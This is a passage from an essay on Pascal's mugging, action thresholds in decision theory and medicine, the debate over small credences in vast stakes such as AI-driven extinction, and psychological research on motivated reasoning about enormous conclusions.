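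Another way to be timid is to ignore very small probabilities. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) recommends treating them as zero whatever is at stake, and Nicholas Smith defended a similar view in 2014. The idea goes back to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. It explains why people can walk past the mugger without calculating anything, but to apply it they have to decide what counts as one possibility. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that whether a probability is small enough to ignore always depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A 1% risk of catastrophe per century is about one in five billion per minute, so a person who considered each minute separately could ignore the risk for the whole century.

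Beckstead and Thomas try to repair the rule by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at each end of a gamble, except to break ties. But if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a vast reward with a probability just above that still beats any certain benefit. And a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above it, of creating one life. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule either recommends long-shot bets again or produces circular preferences.

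People can also be almost certain that the mugger is lying, and more certain the more he offers. This lets them keep reasoning by expected value, but it risks choosing beliefs for the sake of the decisions they lead to. Yudkowsky says he can't see how else to make the sums converge. Hanson's argument reduces this risk by giving a reason for the doubt that has nothing to do with wanting to keep the five dollars, though it doesn't apply to the devil, who states the probabilities truthfully.

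The last option is to accept the result, as the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson does in defending what he calls fanaticism, which is nearly the same as recklessness. Intuition is unreliable about very large numbers, so the apparent absurdity of the final ticket may be only weak evidence against recklessness. But recklessness has other consequences, as in the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the gamble is better than any prize it offers. People would therefore want to swap whatever they won for another go.

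Recklessness also leads back to Pascal's original wager. A reckless person prefers a tiny chance of some enormously long but finite life to a certain 100 years. Living forever is better still, so they must also prefer the same chance of eternal life, however small it is. The mugging was supposed to avoid infinite rewards, but anyone who pays the mugger on principle will find it hard to refuse a wager that offers one.

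In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) suggests that, since every option has a serious drawback, people can stop using decision theory when it leads to paradox, as most already do. But it is hard to know when values are too large for the theory, and someone could use the same excuse to dismiss an inconvenient calculation about asteroids.

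### High stakes without tiny chances

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, describes the opposite mistake. Someone says that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, could give a person another thousand years of life, and a critic replies that this is a form of Pascal's wager. The critic is objecting to the size of the payoff, but Pascal's wager is suspect because the probability is tiny and only the payoff supports taking the bet. Cryonics may well have a tiny chance of working, but the critic has to argue for that separately.

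Most of the enormous claims about AI in this debate don't rest on tiny probabilities. Irving's and Karnofsky's figures are well above 10%, and even the sceptical calculation by Bentham's Bulldog gives 2.6%. These estimates could all be far too high, but a critic has to show that they are, and comparing them to Pascal's mugging doesn't show it.

A probability can also be very small without raising Pascal's problem. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of buildings, which collapse at a rate of perhaps one per million structures per year or less because engineers work hard to keep the rate low. Pilots likewise train for emergencies that most of them will never face, and hardly anyone considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. The asteroid surveys that Kaas discussed also guard against a very unlikely disaster. In these cases people have evidence for the probability,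 and the precautions can be worthwhile without counting trillions of future lives.

Tiny probabilities enter when an argument moves from a claim about the world to what one person can do about it. Suppose a donation lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 100 billion. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it saves 0.08 expected lives, which a donor can compare with other uses of the money. If a million people give the same amount with the same effect, together they lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. But if the donation looks worthwhile only after adding 10³⁰ future people, the case for it depends on multiplying a tiny and very uncertain number by a vast one.

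Balfour (2021) builds a mugging from this kind of reasoning in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He claims no magical powers and relies only on plausible claims about how long humanity might last and on the minuscule chance that an everyday action could affect its future. The descendant can use the leverage penalty to refuse if he accepts the doomsday argument that comes with it. Otherwise, he should buy the pint unless he can refuse on one of the other grounds.

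## The view that stakes should change decisions and leave beliefs alone

The leverage penalty protects people from the mugger by changing what they believe. Many philosophers instead hold that a person's credence should depend only on the evidence, and that the stakes determine how high that credence must be before the person acts. On this view, someone can still doubt an enormous claim because similar claims have a poor record or because the argument for it looks weak, but the amount that would be lost if the claim were true is not a further reason to doubt it.

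Medicine already separates beliefs from decisions. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* explains that the probability of a disease expresses a belief about the patient's condition, while a decision to treat also has to take into account how safe and effective the treatment is.

### The action threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if some danger is real. By expected value, a person with credence p in the danger should take the precaution when

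p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

People who plan around weather forecasts have long used this rule. Suppose a snow crew costs $4,000 in overtime and a storm would cost $1 million without the crew. The manager should call in the crew whenever the chance of a storm is above 0.4%, which includes days when it almost certainly won't snow.

If the precaution costs 1 and the loss is 1,000, the threshold for acting is 0.1%. Someone with a credence of 2% should act. A sceptic who halves that credence because the conclusion sounds too big still has 1%, ten times the threshold. The sceptic would have to halve the original figure five times to change the decision.

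How much their disagreement matters depends on the cost of the precaution.

| Cost of the precaution | Threshold for a loss of 1,000 | Credence of 2% | Credence of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| 15 | 1.5% | Act | Don't act |
| 100 | 10% | Don't act | Don't act |

The two people disagree about what to do only when the precaution costs between 10 and 20. Enormous dangers often seem to require expensive responses, such as halting a whole industry, so a sceptic's doubts can still matter a great deal.

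L also has to be the loss that the precaution would prevent. Quoting the size of the whole catastrophe can easily make a weak plan look compelling. If a precaution that costs 1 works only one time in twenty, it prevents an expected loss of 50 rather than 1,000, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 2%. The person with a credence of 2% is now indifferent, and the sceptic should do nothing.

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out a similar threshold in 1975 for treatments that can harm healthy people. *The threshold model revisited* describes a model in which a doctor compares the expected results of treating and not treating. If H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease and B is the benefit of treating someone who does, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds H/(H + B). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

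*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable, with lung cancer, where they want to be nearly certain before starting toxic chemotherapy. A doctor who gives malaria drugs to a feverish patient may believe that the patient probably has something else. The deadliness of malaria shouldn't change how likely the doctor thinks the diagnosis is.

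### When to look for more evidence

Doctors can also order a test. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two probability thresholds. A doctor does nothing below the lower one, treats at once above the higher one, and tests in between.

Suppose a precaution costs 100 and would prevent a loss of 1,000. A study that costs 5 would detect the danger 90% of the time if it is real and give a false alarm 10% of the time if it isn't. For someone with a 5% credence that the danger is real, doing nothing has an expected cost of 50, and acting at once costs 100. Paying for the study and following its result has an expected cost of 24, made up of 5 for the study, 14 for the precaution (which the study would recommend 14% of the time) and 5 for dangers that the study misses.

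With these numbers, the study is the best choice for any credence between about 2% and 47%, assuming the danger won't strike before the study is finished. If a real danger has a one in five chance of striking before then, acting at once becomes the best choice above about 25%.

More evidence has no practical value if it can't change the decision. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes this point about medical tests. Someone who has 2% credence in a claim, and needs only 0.1% to act on it, shouldn't delay for a study that could at most halve their credence, because 1% would still be enough to act.

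### Rudner and the cost of error

Separating belief from decision is harder if people have to accept some claims and reject others rather than give each a probability. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that ethical judgments are part of science itself. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

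Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this. In a 1959 article quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leading physicists, had told her he would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower. With two billion people alive, a chance of three in a million amounts to 6,000 expected deaths, without counting later generations.

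But this is a second-hand account from fourteen years after the test. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, nine times lower. The physicist Hans Bethe told Horgan it had never occurred to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. It is therefore doubtful that the project ever applied a precise limit.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests give a batch of polio vaccine a 99.9% chance of being free of live virus. That might be enough for a vet vaccinating a pet monkey, but not for a doctor vaccinating a child. A single verdict of safe or unsafe can't suit both of them, but if the scientist reports the probability instead, each can apply their own threshold.

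Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 99.9% is accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is 99.9%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that Rudner's objection was one of the weightiest against his view, and that his view required a satisfactory theory of probability and bore little resemblance to ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

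Jeffrey has the better argument about what an ideal scientist would do, since a single verdict can't suit everybody who might use it. But advisers have to choose how to communicate. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. For example, an adviser choosing between calling a disaster "unlikely" and "a serious possibility" may reasonably consider what the minister will do after hearing each phrase, and needn't change their own credence to do so.

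Jeffrey also applied the threshold to an argument in Plato. Meno doubts that inquiry can ever produce knowledge, and Socrates answers that people will be better and braver if they inquire anyway. For amusement, Jeffrey gave knowledge a value of 1,000 and found that inquiry was worthwhile even if its chance of success was only 0.001. Socrates can therefore commit to inquiry without believing that it will work.

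### Whether knowledge depends on the stakes

Some philosophers, including Jason Stanley, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, think the stakes do affect what a person knows. On their view, remembering that you turned off the stove may be enough to know it is off if you are going out for five minutes to collect the mail, but may not be enough if you are leaving for a week and a mistake could destroy your home.

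Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019), in *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism*, tested whether ordinary people judge such cases this way. They wrote six stories, each with four levels of stakes. In one story, a researcher makes a vaccine by following a checklist. At the lowest level, a mistake would give one volunteer mild cold symptoms. At the highest, it would kill 100 volunteers after days of excruciating pain.

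In the first experiment, Elaine's evidence stayed the same at every level of stakes, and 97 participants rated how far they agreed that she knew, or didn't know, that she was making the vaccine correctly. The stakes made no detectable difference in any of the six stories. The researchers also repeated an earlier experiment in which Chandra Sripada and Stanley had found an effect. The repeat showed a small effect, but only in a pair of stories where the original study had found none.

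In another experiment, 109 participants said how many times Elaine would need to consult her checklist *before* she knew. Here people asked for more checks when more was at stake in all six stories. In the vaccine story, the number stopped rising once 15 lives were at risk.

One explanation is that participants were really answering a practical question about how much checking Elaine ought to do. Francis and colleagues reply that higher stakes also affected answers about how often she could check and still not know, a question that didn't mention what she needed to do. But they also report a cross-cultural study that found an effect of stakes on knowledge in only three of 19 nationalities.

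On balance, the experiments better fit the view that stakes affect how much people should check than the view that stakes affect what they know, but they don't settle the question. In the first experiment, agreement that Elaine had knowledge was so strong that there was little room for an effect to appear, and participants may have assumed that she would be more careful when lives were at risk. How people use the word "know" also can't establish how they should reason.

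The stakes can affect whether you know something without affecting how confident you are in it. You could be 99% sure that the stove is off whether the stakes are low or high, and the stakes would determine only whether being 99% sure counts as knowing.

### Credence that responds to the stakes

Gao, in *Should credence be sensitive to practical factors?*, goes further and argues that credences themselves should respond to stakes. Psychological studies suggest that people become less confident when a mistake would be costly and more confident when they are in a hurry. In Gao's example, you taste a free sample of a salmon sandwich and become 80% confident it contains no peanuts. If you are buying the sandwich for a friend with a serious peanut allergy, your confidence might be only 70%. If the friend has no allergy and will arrive any minute, it might be 90%.

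The usual objection to letting stakes change credences is that someone who does so will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Hannah is 80% confident that a claim is true and pays $4 for a ticket that pays $5 if it is. She is then offered a bet for thousands of dollars, and the higher stakes lower her confidence to 60%. She now thinks $2 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $5 if the claim is false, so she buys one. She has spent $6 on two tickets that will pay $5 between them.

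Gao accepts that this isn't ideally rational, but defends it as a good strategy for people with limited time and attention, because it makes them investigate more when a mistake would matter more. This is a reasonable defence of the habit, but someone who also lets the stakes set their threshold for action would count the stakes twice. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% credence in some danger, and the stakes set the threshold for taking a precaution at 10%. If fear of the danger pushes the person's credence to 12%, they will take the precaution even though the evidence and the stakes together don't justify it.

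None of these views gives a reason to disbelieve enormous conclusions in particular. Gao's version pulls credences towards 50%, so it would lower a 90% credence in catastrophe but *raise* a 1% credence. Rudner's most serious examples were reassuring claims that a drug isn't poisonous and that a bomb won't start a chain reaction. If the risk of a harmful mistake raises the standard of proof, it does so for "there is no danger" too, and for "there is a danger" when a false alarm would be harmful.

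### What a 1% credence can do

The threshold for acting becomes very low when the possible loss is the whole future of humanity. In 2025, the philosophers Richard Yetter Chappell and David Thorstad debated how far this allows people to act on a low credence.

Their dispute concerned a 2022 paper by Thorstad on the Time of Perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad argued that without such a fall, preventing a catastrophe achieves surprisingly little, because another is likely to follow. At a 20% risk per century, humanity would last only four more centuries on average after surviving this one. Thorstad thought the hypothesis was probably false, and concluded that high risk may be a reason to doubt that reducing it is overwhelmingly important.

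Chappell objected that "probably false" isn't enough. To calculate an expected value, a person must average over every model they take seriously, rather than use only the best one. The table does this for someone who thinks that surviving this century leads either to four more centuries or to ten million.

| Credence in the long future | Expected further centuries |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | about 100,000 |
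| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 14 |
| 1 in a billion | 4.01 |

The long future supplies most of the expected value unless its probability is below about 1 in 2.5 million. Chappell therefore argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, whatever the other 99% looks like. He drew on Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's point that the chance of a flaw in an argument can be far larger than a tiny probability calculated from it. He made an exception for cases where an equally credible possibility points the other way and cancels the first. He also allowed people to give a claim a vanishingly small credence if they sincerely think it deserves one, and he dismisses Pascal's muggers on that basis.

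In December 2025, Thorstad called this kind of reasoning the "nontrivial probability gambit" and complained that it gives implausible claims a probability high enough to matter without new evidence. Anyone can invent a scenario with huge stakes, such as everybody in the future being tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Thorstad would give that hypothesis a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities because they contradict one another.

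The Time of Perils hypothesis is less silly, but the versions that support the largest estimates combine several strong claims: the risk is now 10 to 20% per century, it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for perhaps a million years or longer. Thorstad doesn't think it's obvious that this combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1%.

He also warned against using the move repeatedly. Someone who answers eight separate doubts by saying "surely there's a 1% chance" has reached a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁶, if each figure is conditional on the ones before it. Monton recommends ignoring possibilities that unlikely.

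Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He had used the 1% to illustrate how expected value works, because the 2022 paper had treated "probably false" as if it were enough. He also thought Thorstad had unfairly placed the whole burden of proof on the other side. He argued that reasonable people disagree about what is implausible to begin with, and that someone who refuses to give a probability will in practice treat it as zero. Thorstad answered that his academic readers already understood uncertainty. He had called the arguments "inconclusive" to let readers judge how improbable the hypothesis was, and he urged Chappell to argue about the probabilities themselves.

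Chappell was right that a claim can be probably false and still dominate the decision, and the 2022 paper should have said so. But the size of the credence then matters, and Thorstad's demand for evidence about it is fair. In the table, the decision depends on whether the credence is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion, and 1% isn't a modest default, even if it sounds like one. A commenter used the law of gravity, under which the force falls with the square of distance, to show how small credences in extreme values can distort an average. If someone gives 93.3% weight to the correct exponent of 2 and splits the rest evenly between 20 and 200, the average exponent is about 9.

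The sceptic needs an argument too, because a credence of 1 in a billion is a very confident belief. Another commenter on Chappell's essay first argued that believers in a long future were the overconfident ones, because they had to give extinction an absurdly low probability in later centuries. The commenter withdrew this after realising that the risk could fall slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived, and the expected future would still be infinite. The mathematics is correct, but the total grows extremely slowly. If the risk starts at 20% and falls in this way (1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and so on), the expected number of further centuries is only about 58, even over the ten million centuries for which the Earth should stay habitable. An enormous figure requires a much faster fall in risk, a huge increase in the number of people per century, or a future that lasts far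 longer than the Earth.

### Treating uncertainty as safety

Refusing to give a probability can also hide a confident prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander criticizes people who call a situation completely uncertain and then conclude that everything will be fine. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. Cowen called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other imaginable future, and recommended going ahead with AI.

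Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, but few people would find that uncertainty reassuring. He considers three ways to defend Cowen's conclusion and rejects them all.

One possible defence is that things very rarely kill all of humanity, but how rarely depends on the reference class. None of about a hundred major inventions has killed everyone, whereas Alexander counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human-like species arose, and says the new species wiped out its predecessor each time. Another might be that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so has a 1% chance. That works only if the outcomes are equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by adding harmless outcomes to the list. Finally, someone might say that a danger has no probability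 until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this to doctors who said early in the COVID-19 pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander's own suggestion, that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, is less convincing. There is no more reason to assume that "AI will kill everyone" and "AI won't kill everyone" are equally likely than there was for the hundred outcomes. After thinking about the question, Alexander himself put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%.

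He also asks what number Cowen means by a "distant possibility", and suggests 33%, 5 to 10%, or 1%. All of these are high enough to justify a precaution with a threshold of 0.1%, but for one with a threshold of 10%, the answer matters a great deal. Cowen could still oppose a cheap precaution by arguing that nobody can foresee its effects either, and that it might do more harm than good. That would be a reason to doubt the precaution without making the danger any less likely.

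## Which way motives push: evidence from psychology

Arguments about whether a danger is a "distant possibility" often turn into accusations about motives. Some people who worry about AI think their critics can't face a frightening conclusion, while some critics think the worriers like to feel important. If one of these motives were much stronger than the other, opinions about enormous conclusions would tend to err in a predictable direction, and a listener could correct for it. Psychologists have tested many of the motives involved, but rarely on claims this large.

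### What motivated reasoning is

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes wanting an accurate answer from wanting a particular one. People who want a particular answer look for reasons that would persuade a neutral observer, and give up the answer if they can't find any. But what they want affects which memories and rules of inference come to mind, and they don't notice that they might have justified the opposite conclusion just as easily. Kunda therefore says they maintain an "illusion of objectivity".

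Scott Alexander, in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, suggests why brains might avoid unpleasant conclusions. People learn to drop plans that end badly, such as a trip to a country full of lions. If the parts of the brain that recognise lions learned by the same rule, they would stop recognising them, because seeing a lion is unpleasant. A person who ignored real lions would soon discover the mistake, but someone who ignores an unpleasant forecast about the next century may never suffer for it.

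It is hard to show that a motive caused a belief. In 1965, researchers found that the US Surgeon General's report on smoking persuaded smokers less than it persuaded non-smokers. This may have been because the smokers wanted to keep smoking, or because they already thought it fairly safe. In the second case, they could have given the report the same weight as everyone else and still ended up less worried. The neuroscientist Seth Herd, in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), describes a recent proof that this problem is general. If researchers know only a rough sign of someone's motives, such as their political party, an unmotivated person with different prior beliefs could have given the same answers.

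The best experiments therefore assign the motive at random. In one that Kunda ran with William Klein, participants saw a man get a perfect score on history questions. Those who expected him to be their partner in a quiz rated him better at history than those who expected to play against him. His future opponents also thought luck mattered more and the average student was better at the game. But even his opponents rated him above average, so the evidence limited how much their motive could bias their judgment.

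Herd describes another experiment, in which people had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Normally, only about 15% tested it correctly, by looking for the evidence that could prove it wrong. When the rule implied that they themselves might die early, and they therefore wanted to reject it, about 50% did.

### Doubting a serious threat

Kunda came closest to testing whether people doubt a claim because it is serious. She gave men and women an article that said caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Among the men, heavy and light consumers didn't differ in how convincing they found it, which counts against the idea that people who like coffee start out with different beliefs about it. The women had chosen their own caffeine habits,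 though, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide.

A more famous study tried to explain why Americans doubted global warming. *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, proposed that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people protect this belief by denying the danger. In the second of its two experiments, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people unscrambled sentences online. Half worked on sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others on sentences saying that it often won't. The task was meant to temporarily strengthen the first group's belief in a just world and weaken the second group's.

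Feinberg and Willer concluded that dire messages without a solution made people with a strong belief in a just world more sceptical of climate change, while dire messages with a solution made them less so. Neither happened among people with a weak belief in a just world. If this pattern were general, it would be a serious problem for anyone warning about an enormous danger that nobody knows how to prevent.

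But the evidence is poor. The second experiment had only about 22 people in each half. Willer and Feinberg themselves later called the original studies underpowered, meaning too small to detect such effects reliably, and planned replications with 6,860 participants (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*). Both also worked on *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). Its five initial replications, with 3,216 people, found only limited evidence that three highly cited kinds of message persuade anyone.

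They then compared the ten most-cited kinds of message in a sample of 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that telling people that scientists agree about human-caused climate change was the best way to convince them that the world had warmed.

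Other large studies don't suggest that frightening messages reliably backfire or reliably work. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes a test on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, in which dire messages made people 12% more willing to share information about the climate. But people may share alarming news without believing it more strongly. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated their earlier experiment in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* and could not confirm that a threatening message makes young adults think the risk is higher.

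### Disliking the remedy

People may also reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this in four studies. In one, 55% of Republicans agreed with a scientific statement about climate change when the proposed solution relied on the free market, but only 22% agreed with the same statement when the solution relied on government regulation. Troy Campbell explained that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem" (Duke Today, 2014).

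The effect isn't limited to conservatives. In the fourth study, about crime, supporters of gun control became more sceptical of a problem when its solution conflicted with their politics.

A difference of 33 percentage points is far larger than the 1 to 4 points in the 2026 megastudy. It probably exaggerates the effect, since each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants, and only some of them were Republicans. Campbell and Kay also worked on the megastudy, whose team found that messages persuaded Democrats and Republicans about equally. That result counts against theories on which a message works much better for one party, although the team didn't directly test the effect of changing the remedy.

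Solution aversion matters here because people who believe an enormous conclusion often ask for a drastic response. If solution aversion is real, someone who would lose their job in a halt to AI development has a much stronger motive to doubt that AI is dangerous than someone who hears only a request for better safety tests. The doubt would then come from the size of the remedy, and the size of the danger would matter only because larger dangers tend to call for larger remedies.

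### Scientists who avoid drama

Scientists have a different reason to play down enormous conclusions. They don't want to look like alarmists. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, in *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because professional norms such as restraint, objectivity and scepticism can make a dramatic finding seem unscientific even when it is well supported.

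One of their examples was the 2007 sea-level projections from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The main range left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists couldn't yet model them well. Including those changes would have made the range more alarming.

This evidence comes from case studies, so it can't show how often scientists err towards caution or by how much. Scientists also had a legitimate reason to leave out a process that nobody could model. But readers could easily mistake the published range for the full range of what might happen, and so underestimate the danger. The same norm may be weaker in fields where a dramatic prediction brings attention and money.

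### When severity makes a danger seem likelier

Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events* (2009), Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn showed people a picture that clearly showed how probable an event was and asked them to estimate the probability. When somebody could control the event, people gave higher estimates if it would be extremely bad than if it would be fairly neutral.

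The researchers thought people were allowing for the consequences of mistakes. Suppose someone thinks a danger has a probability between 10 and 30%, with every value in that range equally likely. The middle of the range is 20%. But if each percentage point of underestimation is nine times as bad as a point of overestimation, the safest number to report is 28%. A listener who takes the 28% at face value and also sets a low threshold for acting because the danger is severe has counted its severity twice.

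These results are compatible with Kunda's. Her heavy caffeine consumers would have had to give something up if they had believed the article, whereas the people in the 2009 experiment could answer cautiously without giving anything up. This suggests, though no experiment here tests it directly, that severity raises estimates when caution requires little sacrifice and lowers them when believing the conclusion would require a lot. A reader with no connection to the technology industry might then overestimate the risk from AI, while an engineer who loves the work might underestimate it.

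The common intuition that large events need large causes could also either raise or lower confidence in an enormous conclusion. In 1979 Clark McCauley and Susan Jacques reported that people think a conspiracy is more likely when an assassin kills a president than when the shots miss. They pointed out that this can be good reasoning. If conspirators succeed 60% of the time and lone gunmen 20% of the time, a president's death favours a conspiracy by a Bayes factor of 3. Forecasters, however, reason from cause to effect. The intuition could make them expect vast consequences from a technology that already looks important, or doubt that a few engineers' decisions could settle the future of civilisation.

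### Wishful thinking

Many enormous forecasts are pleasant. Messer's "most magical age in human history" is one, and people might believe it because they want to. In a 1951 experiment that Kunda discusses, children guessed whether the next card from a mixed pack would have a picture. More of them predicted a picture when a picture card would win them a point than when it would lose them one, even though they knew how many picture cards were in the pack.

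A guess about a card isn't a credence, though. A child who knows the chance is 50% still has to say yes or no, and loses nothing by picking the nicer answer. Kunda noted that most studies of this kind didn't measure probabilities directly. Their participants may have agreed that the chance was 60% and differed only over whether to call that "slightly" or "somewhat" likely. One study did find an effect on the estimates themselves, but its participants also gave higher probabilities to the less common events, so the result is hard to interpret.

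Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reached a similar conclusion in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), a review of the experiments. They found robust evidence of wishful thinking when people guessed the outcome of a chance event, such as drawing a card, but much weaker evidence that wishes change the probabilities people state. This is a reason to ask forecasters for a probability as well as a prediction. However, the experiments mostly used simple games, and it is far easier to find a respectable argument for what one hopes when the question is about the next hundred years.

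### Extreme beliefs and felt certainty

People with extreme beliefs tend to be more certain of them. In *Extremists are more confident*, Heinzelmann and Tran report five studies in which participants mostly rated moral claims about genetic technology. The table gives the correlation between how extreme an answer was and how confident the participant felt about it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always rise together.

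| Participants analysed | Correlation between extremity and confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 79 online workers | 0.63 |
| 33 teenagers at weekend workshops | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| 16 members of the public at a conference on genome editing | 0.75 |
| 48 students in a computer laboratory | 0.59 |

The remaining study had 27 participants and used speed as a sign of confidence. People gave extreme ratings faster, but the correlations were weaker, at around 0.2. Among the students, answers one step closer to either end of a six-point scale came with about 14 points more confidence out of 100. Discussing a claim in an online chat also made the students more confident in their answers, raising their average confidence from 75.5 to 81.9. It barely changed for claims they hadn't discussed.

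This could simply be because people with more evidence hold stronger views, or because people with no opinion pick an answer near the middle, as Heinzelmann and Tran mention. The result also doesn't favour enormous conclusions, because "strongly disagree" is as extreme as "strongly agree". Someone who is certain that AI will never matter much holds an extreme view in this sense, while Karnofsky's one in six is a moderate credence in an extreme outcome. Listeners prefer confident advisers, so they may hear too much from both ends of the debate.

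### What advocates and critics have to gain

People who promote an enormous conclusion can gain a sense of purpose, the respect of others who believe it, and salaries or grants that depend on its importance. MacAskill suspected a more altruistic motive in himself. He wants more action to prevent extinction, so he would be glad if people who don't share his values thought the risk was high, even if it was low.

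He attributed Li Si's remark about the "one moment in 10,000 ages" to the vividness of current events, but Li Si was also trying to persuade the king of Qin to go to war. Li Si warned that if the king waited, the feudal lords would recover and form an alliance that nobody could conquer. An adviser who wants a war has an obvious reason to say that the opportunity won't come again, so the remark could equally be advocacy.

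Critics may own shares in AI companies, have built a reputation on the opposite view, or just want life to go on as it is. AI companies can gain by exaggerating how powerful their systems will become, since investors will pay for a technology that could transform the world, and by playing down how dangerous they are, since governments may restrict a technology that could destroy the world. Anyone who assumes that such a company always exaggerates, or always understates, will misjudge one of these claims.

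People who expect a disaster have reasons to hope they are mistaken, and many of them like technology. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called violet hour agreed that there are plenty of incentives to reach rosier conclusions, but added that someone who has reached a pessimistic conclusion through faulty reasoning may still not welcome correction, because it is hard to accept that you did badly at something you care about. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the psychologist Dan Kahan says that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they want its conclusion to be true, and warns that people may see motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them.

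Herd thinks motives can distort AI forecasts in either direction, because a researcher may look forward to a bright future or take pride in being willing to face doom. Experts also frame the problem differently. In 2022 Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%, which he raised to 10% the following year. Nate Soares listed three things that must all go right to avoid one, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. Herd could reconcile the two approaches, but only with deliberate effort. Someone who already leans one way is likely to choose the list that supports their view and never try the other.

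### How large the bias could be

Herd tried to estimate the total effect of such biases. In the studies Herd reviewed, people typically rated evidence for their own side about 8 to 16% better, remembered it up to 10% better, and were nearly twice as likely to choose to read it. Herd converted each of these effects into a Bayes factor, guessed the factors for the choice of framing and for the influence of friends and colleagues, and multiplied them all. The table shows how the combined bias would affect four people who should have a credence of 50%.

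| Type of person | Combined bias, as a Bayes factor | Resulting credence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works very hard to avoid bias | 1.4 | 58% |
| Careful about which evidence to read | 2.3 | 69% |
| Typical participant in a study | 6.6 | 87% |
| Strongly motivated, in an echo chamber | 45 | 98% |

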